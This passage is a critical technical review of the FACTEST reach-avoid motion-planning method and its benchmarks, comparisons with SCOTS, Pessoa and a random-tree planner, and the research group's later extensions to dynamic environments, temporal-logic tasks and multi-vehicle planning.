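| Z-tunnel | hovercraft, underwater vehicle | 5, 10 | 0.173, 1.732 | 0.029, 0.029 | 4 | 1 |

Fourteen runs took less than one second, but both runs on the SCOTS scenario took more than 1.5 seconds, although the abstract puts all running times below one second. The abstract also counts eight scenarios. The other two, a simple and a difficult flat map, appear only in the comparison with a random-tree planner.

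The vehicle hardly affects the running time. The underwater vehicle has six state variables and the hovercraft four, yet their times in the tunnels are almost identical because the solver works only with positions in the workspace. This is the clearest advantage over methods that divide the full state space into cells. The vehicle does have an indirect effect through its error bound, and Fan and colleagues say this is why the car needed 25 pieces on the Barrier map and the robot 22.

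The algorithm takes much longer when the starting state is less certain. On the Zigzag map, its running time for the car model rose about 25-fold when the radius of the initial set grew from 0.2 to 0.8, mostly because it had to find 16 plans instead of one.

Miller's *Research* page links to the code and a virtual machine for replicating the results, so readers can check whether the six robot runs used the website's mistaken limit for the heading term.

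### The comparison with the SCOTS tool and Pessoa

Fan and colleagues compared FACTEST directly with only two tools, SCOTS and Pessoa, both based on discrete abstraction, and on only one map, the SCOTS scenario. They discussed FaSTrack with its developers but found it difficult to add new vehicle models, and the existing code for RTD was also written for specific vehicles. For the car, FACTEST took 1.541 seconds, compared with 513 seconds for the SCOTS tool and 14,044 seconds for Pessoa.

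Fan and colleagues did not run either of the other tools. They took both times from Rungger and Zamani, in *SCOTS* (2016), who had in turn copied the Pessoa time from a 2012 paper that used a slower processor. The same table in Rungger and Zamani's paper has two more entries, which Fan and colleagues leave out:

| Tool | Building the abstraction (s) | Finding the controller (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
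| Pessoa | 13,509 | 535 | 14,044 |
| SCOTS tool, first run | 100 | 413 | 513 |
| SCOTS tool, second run | 53 | 210 | 263 |
| UniBW tool | 2.33 | 0.22 | 2.55 |
| FACTEST | none | 1.541 | 1.541 |

In its second run, the SCOTS tool left the obstacles out of the grid from the start, which halved the time. The UniBW tool, an unreleased program from the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, was about 200 times faster than the first SCOTS run. Rungger and Zamani attribute the difference to a more efficient data structure and a better search algorithm. So most of the gap between FACTEST and the SCOTS tool comes from how the SCOTS tool was programmed, and a well-programmed abstraction tool was already almost as fast as FACTEST on this map. Fan and colleagues could not have run the UniBW tool, but its time was in the table they quoted. The result is weak evidence about vehicles with more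 state variables, for which the number of cells would still grow very rapidly.

The tools also solve different problems. The abstraction tools compute a controller for every grid cell from which they can guarantee arrival at the target. Rungger and Zamani don't report the number of such cells, and their task has only one starting point, but the full grid has about 91,000 cells, including those blocked by obstacles. FACTEST computed one plan for an initial set of radius 0.07. If it used the map at its original scale, that set covers less of the map than one grid cell, which is 0.2 wide. FACTEST could compute about 330 such plans in 513 seconds, far too few to cover the whole map with sets of that size, although larger sets may be possible in open areas.

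The car model in the SCOTS scenario differs slightly from the FACTEST one, although Fan and colleagues write that they are the same. The original problem comes from *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* by Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), where the car has a bounded speed and a bounded steering angle. At a speed of 1, that car can turn at no more than about 1.56 radians per second, and it cannot turn on the spot. The FACTEST car can turn faster at that speed and can also turn on the spot.

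This difference probably matters a lot on this map. The target in the original problem is a square 0.5 wide, so shrinking it leaves something to aim for only if the bound on segment 26 is at most 0.25. By the formula for the car, this requires a steering gain $k_2$ of at least 1,800. If a car at speed 1 started 0.07 to one side of its plan, facing the right way, the controller would then command it to turn at 126 radians per second, about 80 times as fast as the original car can turn. If FACTEST kept the original scale and target, as this calculation assumes, its controller for this map would be useless on the car for which the other tools solved the problem.

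FACTEST also gives a stronger safety guarantee, because it keeps the car clear of obstacles at every moment, while the original problem requires this only at sampling times 0.3 time units apart. A car at full speed covers more than the width of a grid cell between samples. However, Reissig and colleagues solved a harder task than reach-avoid on this map, patrolling between two regions forever, and needed 2.79 seconds in total.

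Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work also differs. SCOTS needs a grid size, a sampling time and a growth bound, which is an upper limit on how far neighbouring trajectories can separate in one step. Reissig and colleagues give a formula for the growth bound that a program can evaluate from the vehicle's equations. FACTEST's time of 1.541 seconds doesn't include the expert's work on the tracking controller and its Lyapunov function.

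### The comparison with a random-tree planner

Fan and colleagues also compared their path search alone, which they call SAT-Plan, with a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). They ran each planner 100 times per map, allowing the RRT up to 5,000 iterations and SAT-Plan up to 100 segments. The RRT never found a path on the SCOTS scenario and failed in about 10 per cent of its runs on the Maze. SAT-Plan was faster overall, and its running time grew much more slowly as the obstacles took up more of the map.

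The RRT came from PythonRobotics, a collection of sample programs in Python. Fan and colleagues note that it was not necessarily optimised, and in an appendix to the version they submitted, they call it "very basic". Yices is a mature solver written in C, so the difference in running times partly reflects the programming languages. The RRT's failures are better evidence than its running times, because a faster program would have hit the same cap of 5,000 iterations. But Fan and colleagues chose that cap, and a random tree that fails within 5,000 iterations may succeed within 50,000. The paper also plots the number of iterations for both planners, but these counts are hard to compare because one iteration of the RRT adds a single random point, while one iteration of SAT-Plan is a complete call to the solver.

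According to the same appendix, the comparison used the original obstacles without bloating, so the paths that either planner found carry no guarantee for a real vehicle. An RRT could also search the bloated map, and a path of straight segments with the required clearance would have the same guarantee whichever planner found it. SAT-Plan does have an advantage that running times don't measure. It tries paths with fewer segments first, so the path it returns has the fewest segments that pass its test, while a basic RRT tends to return paths with many small segments, each of which would widen the tube.

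### What the simulations can't show

All the tests were run in simulation, on fully known maps that did not change. The simulated vehicles follow the same equations as the proof, so their staying inside the predicted tube confirms only that the mathematics and the program are correct. The tests did not include slipping tyres, slow motors or faulty position readings, all of which would violate the proof's assumptions. A misplaced obstacle on the map would also invalidate the guarantee.

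Fan and colleagues call the running times encouraging for online use with moving obstacles, but they do not test this in the 2020 paper. A vehicle that replans while driving needs a limit on how long a search can take, but the table gives only one time for each case. The slowest searches may well be the ones that fail, because the algorithm tries every number of segments up to the limit before it divides a set, and then starts again on each piece. Even the 0.915 seconds for the largest Zigzag test would be long on a road, because a car moving at 15 metres per second covers almost 14 metres in that time.

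## After 2020: extensions and the group's later direction

The error bound in the 2020 paper grows at every corner because it does not account for how the car recovers between corners. Miller, Fan and Mitra tried to include that recovery in *Fast Nonlinear Controller Synthesis using Reachability Analysis*, a manuscript without a date or venue. They probably wrote it at about the same time as the 2020 paper, since it cites the group's earlier work on RealSyn but not that paper. It also cites a software manual from 2020 and lists Fan at Caltech, and she was at MIT by the time of a joint paper in July 2021. The manuscript seems to have remained unpublished, since it is missing from Mitra's list of publications and preprints and from the computer science bibliography dblp.

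### Letting the error shrink before the next corner

The car's error equations contain the planned speed and turning rate, but not the planned position or direction. On straight segments at a fixed speed, the error therefore follows the same equations every time, and one computation can serve all segments. A reachability tool starts from a large set of possible errors and computes a sequence of sets that contain the error at successive times. The sets shrink as the controller pulls the car toward the plan. Miller and colleagues use the sequence as follows:

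1. Find the smallest set in the sequence that contains every possible error at the start of the segment.
2. Follow the sequence from there for a time $T_{\min}$, the shortest time that the car may spend on a segment. The largest radius along the way is the error bound for this segment.
3. Take the radius at the end, add the most that a corner can contribute, and start the next segment with the sum.

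The bound also holds for segments longer than $T_{\min}$ if the sets have stopped growing by then. For example, suppose the error halves during $T_{\min}$ and each corner adds 0.3. The error at the start of a segment then levels off at 0.6 however many corners the path has, whereas the 2020 bound has no such limit.

With this approach, the engineer also does not have to search for a Lyapunov function, but the planner must make every segment at least as long as the speed multiplied by $T_{\min}$. It measures length by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, which keeps the constraint simple but overstates the length of a diagonal segment by about 40 per cent. The solver can therefore accept a diagonal segment that lasts only 0.71 $T_{\min}$, and the error bound is unproven for such a segment. On a flat map, multiplying the required length by $\sqrt2$ would ensure that every segment lasts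 at least $T_{\min}$.

Miller and colleagues also replaced the SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Each face of an obstacle has a variable that is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, both ends of the segment must lie beyond that face, and if it is 0, the constraint does not apply. At least one of these variables must be 1 for each obstacle, which reproduces the same-face test of the 2020 paper.

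Their results for the car depend heavily on $T_{\min}$:

| Map | Size of initial set | Result with $T_{\min}$ = 0.25 s | Result with $T_{\min}$ = 0.125 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 0.707 | 22 pieces, 2.6 s | failed after 25 s |
| Zigzag | 0.707 | 1 piece, 0.1 s | failed after 33 s |
| Maze | 0.5 | 10 pieces, 10 s | failed after 89 s |
| Hallway | 1.118 | 19 pieces, 1.3 s | 19 pieces, 1.1 s |

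If $T_{\min}$ is too short, the error has no time to shrink. If $T_{\min}$ is too long, the segments don't fit between the obstacles. A search on the Hallway map with a $T_{\min}$ of one second failed for this reason. Every failed search took longer than the successful ones, which is a problem for a vehicle that has to replan while driving.

In a comparison on the Barrier map, the reachability bound needed 22 pieces and 2.524 seconds, while the Lyapunov bound needed 25 pieces and 0.697 seconds. Miller and colleagues attribute the extra time to the search through the sequence of sets. However, the Lyapunov time matches the 2020 paper's to the millisecond. If they copied it from there, the comparison also mixes two different solvers.

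Saving three pieces out of 25 is a small gain. In the 2020 paper, the robot, which moves exactly like the car, already needed only 22 pieces with a Lyapunov bound. The benefit seems larger on the Zigzag map, where one plan covered an initial set of size 0.707, while the 2020 method needed several for a set of size 0.4 (six in the paper, four in the results on the FACTEST website). This comparison assumes that both used the same Zigzag map and controller gains.

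### Moving obstacles and limited sight

In *Planning in Dynamic and Partially Unknown Environments* (2021), Miller, Fan and Mitra dropped the assumption of a fixed, fully known map. The vehicle replans every $T_S$ seconds, using what it can perceive nearby.

Miller and colleagues model the perception system as a "perception oracle". When the vehicle queries it, the oracle returns a region within a distance $d_P$ for each moment of the next $T_P$ seconds, and that region must be free at that moment. The oracle may report free space as occupied, but never the reverse. For example, it must mark every place where a pedestrian could be over the next few seconds. They concede that this definition may be too strong, since real perception software satisfies it only with some probability, and suggest using confidence bounds instead.

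While the vehicle follows one plan, the planner computes the next from the oracle's latest answer. That answer is $2T_S$ old by the time the vehicle finishes the plan, so they require $T_P > 2T_S$. They also require the oracle's range to be at least the combined distance that the vehicle and the fastest obstacle can travel towards each other in $T_S$. By their own timing, this seems to be half of what is needed, because an obstacle just out of range at one query can approach for $2T_S$ before the vehicle starts following a plan that accounts for it.

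Waypoints now have times as well as positions, and obstacles are shapes in space and time. The same-face test still works with time as an extra coordinate, so a plan can cross a spot after a pedestrian has left it. Because a car behaves the same way at any position and heading, the planner needs only one reachable set for the error bounds, and shifts and rotates that set to fit each segment. The method comes from the group's verification research, where Hussein Sibai, Mitra and others had used such symmetries to avoid repeated computations.

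The vehicle provably avoids collisions for as long as the planner keeps finding plans in time. If the planner fails, the algorithm exits and a backup controller has to take over. With $T_P = 4$ and $T_S = 1$, the old plan is still safe for another two seconds, but with $T_S = 2$ no time is left. Miller and colleagues leave the backup controller's design to future work. They also leave open when the vehicle is certain to make progress toward its goal.

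They tested the planner on a simulated car crossing an intersection among 12 or 105 pedestrians. The pedestrians' movements came from a recorded dataset, so they did not react to the car. The planner typically found a safe path in under a second when one existed. In the nine reported runs, the smallest distance to a pedestrian ranged from 0.77 to 3.5 metres. The car's speed limit was between 1 and 4 metres per second, far below normal traffic speeds.

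Miller and colleagues conclude that slower driving leaves more room. Lowering the speed limit from 2 to 1 metre per second raised the smallest distance from 1.4 to 3.5 metres, but raising the limit to 4 metres per second also increased the distance, to 2.3 metres. Each setting was run only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

They also compared the planner with model predictive control. Model predictive control was faster when the lookahead time was well chosen, but it timed out when the lookahead was too long or there were too many obstacles. They did not claim their planner was clearly better, but recommended it where a vehicle needs to plan several seconds ahead.

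### Tasks that never end

Miller's 2024 dissertation, *Hierarchical synthesis for finite and infinite horizon specifications of nonlinear systems*, which Mitra supervised, extends the approach to tasks that never end. For example, a patrol robot may have to keep returning to two rooms and never enter a third. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or repeatedly.

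An algorithm translates the requirement into an automaton, a finite graph whose accepted paths are exactly the sequences of events that satisfy the requirement. It then treats each step along such a path as a reach-avoid problem and solves it with the earlier method. Running the resulting controllers one after another satisfies the whole requirement. Miller describes this as the first synthesis algorithm for infinite-horizon tasks that does not divide the state space into cells. Abstraction tools could already solve patrol tasks, but only by dividing the state space this way.

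The 2020 error bound only grows, which makes it hard to guarantee that a car can repeat a route forever. Suppose the car starts anywhere in a disc of radius $r$ and must return to the same disc. A single plan from the centre cannot guarantee this, because the bound after $i$ segments is $\sqrt{r^2+4i/k_2}$, which always exceeds $r$. Dividing the disc into smaller pieces, each with its own plan, solves the problem. For $r = 1$, $k_2 = 100$ and plans of four segments, pieces of radius 0.5 give a final bound of 0.64, so a plan that ends at the disc's centre brings the car back inside the disc. The car next follows the plan for whichever piece it is in, and the process repeats.

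The dissertation also includes the perception oracle. The software now consists of FACTEST for static maps and two extensions, FACTEST+ for dynamic surroundings and ω-FACTEST for endless tasks.

### Several vehicles, and use by others

Fan continued this line of research at MIT. In *Multi-agent Motion Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Dawei Sun, Jingkai Chen, Mitra and Fan applied the combination of straight-line paths and tracking controllers from earlier reach-avoid work to teams of vehicles. Signal temporal logic adds deadlines and durations to a requirement, such as reaching a charging station within ten seconds and staying for five. Their planner divides the work among the vehicles and uses MILP to find all the paths together. The constraints include the tracking errors, so vehicles that follow these paths provably meet the requirement without colliding. MILP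 can also search for the best plan by some measure, whereas the 2020 algorithm returned the first one it found.

In a 2023 profile for the University of Virginia's Link Lab, Miller describes combining synthesis with game theory for several agents and applying her techniques to autonomy in space. Mitra's publication list includes a paper with Miller on motion planning as a game (2022) and one with Miller and Sean Phillips on safe satellite navigation (2024).

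There is less evidence that other groups adopted FACTEST. ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools, lists it as a synthesis tool, but a listing does not show use. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) also uses an optimiser to pass straight-line waypoints to a tracking controller, but this design is common enough to have arisen independently. Miller also helped create GRAIC, a simulated racing competition for decision and control algorithms. Her *Research* page lists it as a separate project from FACTEST, so the competition is not evidence that entrants used the tool.

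### The three tasks left open in 2020

The group's later planners still build reference paths from straight segments. The manuscript reduces the effect of corners by spacing them out, and the 2021 paper lets the planned speed vary from one segment to the next. Outside the group, the 2026 methods of Xue and Yong and of Li, Kurtz and colleagues avoid sudden jumps in the plan.

Miller and colleagues again list actuator limits as future work in the manuscript. The 2021 planner limits the planned speed but not how sharply the controller may steer to follow the plan, which was the main difficulty in 2020. Outside the group, Victor Gaßmann and Matthias Althoff design the planned inputs and the feedback rule together for nonlinear systems with disturbances and input limits, and use reachability analysis to ensure the result is correct. The method of Li, Kurtz and colleagues can also handle such limits.

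Reachability analysis automates the error bound but not the design of the tracking controller. Both the manuscript and the 2021 paper assume the controller is given. Miller and colleagues suggest learned controllers as future work, and Li, Kurtz and colleagues have since taken that step.

*Backstepping Reach-avoid Controller Synthesis for Multi-input Multi-output Systems with Mixed Relative Degrees* (2025) presents a method that needs no reference path. An optimiser first finds a controller for a much simpler system, a point whose velocity can be set directly. A standard technique called backstepping then extends this controller to the full vehicle one layer of its dynamics at a time, which requires the vehicle's equations to have a layered structure. Only the simple system requires heavy computation. The simulated tests include a car on a racetrack.

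### Verification and synthesis in Mitra's group

The 2020 paper extended the existing synthesis research of Mitra's group to nonlinear vehicles. The group was already working on both verification and synthesis, and it continued to do both afterwards. Hongxu Chen and Mitra published a paper on synthesising and verifying a gear-shift controller for electric vehicles in 2014, a year before the SMT-based work of Huang and colleagues. A synthesis paper on linear systems with adversaries followed in 2016, and RealSyn in 2018. Also in 2018, DryVR 2.0 added controller synthesis to what had been a verification tool.

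The group's verification work did not decline after 2020. Mitra's publication list has 33 entries for 2021 to 2023, including theses and his textbook, *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*. Judging by the titles, five are about constructing controllers or motion plans, including the journal version of RealSyn. Eleven have "verifying" or "verification" in the title. That count leaves out other verification papers, such as the one on Verse, a library for verifying scenarios with several vehicles.

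The group's work on synthesis seems to have depended largely on a few students. Fan led the work on RealSyn and the 2020 paper, and Miller led most of what followed. Fan finished her doctorate in 2019, and Miller joined the Air Force Research Laboratory after finishing hers in 2024. The group still builds controllers, but its recent papers in this area are mainly about drones that navigate by camera and are trained in photorealistic simulation.

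Mitra does not mention a change of direction in his descriptions of his own research either. On his 2026 home page at the University of Illinois, he lists his fields as "Autonomy and robotics, verification, hybrid systems" (hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches between modes). According to a biography on the website of SoS-VO, a security research network, his group has developed tools for both "control synthesis and verification". He titled his 2024 keynote at a leading hybrid systems conference "Data-driven Verification of Autonomous Systems".

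After 2020, much of the group's verification work turned to vehicles that estimate their position with neural networks, which are hard to describe with equations. In 2023 Angello Astorga, Chiao Hsieh, P. Madhusudan and Mitra published a paper on perception contracts, which specify how accurate a perception system must be for the vehicle to remain safe. In 2025 the group presented abstract rendering, which applies the idea behind reachability analysis to images by computing every image a camera could capture from a range of positions.

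This research addresses a weakness of the synthesis work. The 2020 method assumes that the vehicle's exact position is available, and the 2021 planner assumes a perception oracle. Whether a real perception system is good enough for such guarantees must still be checked, which is a verification problem.
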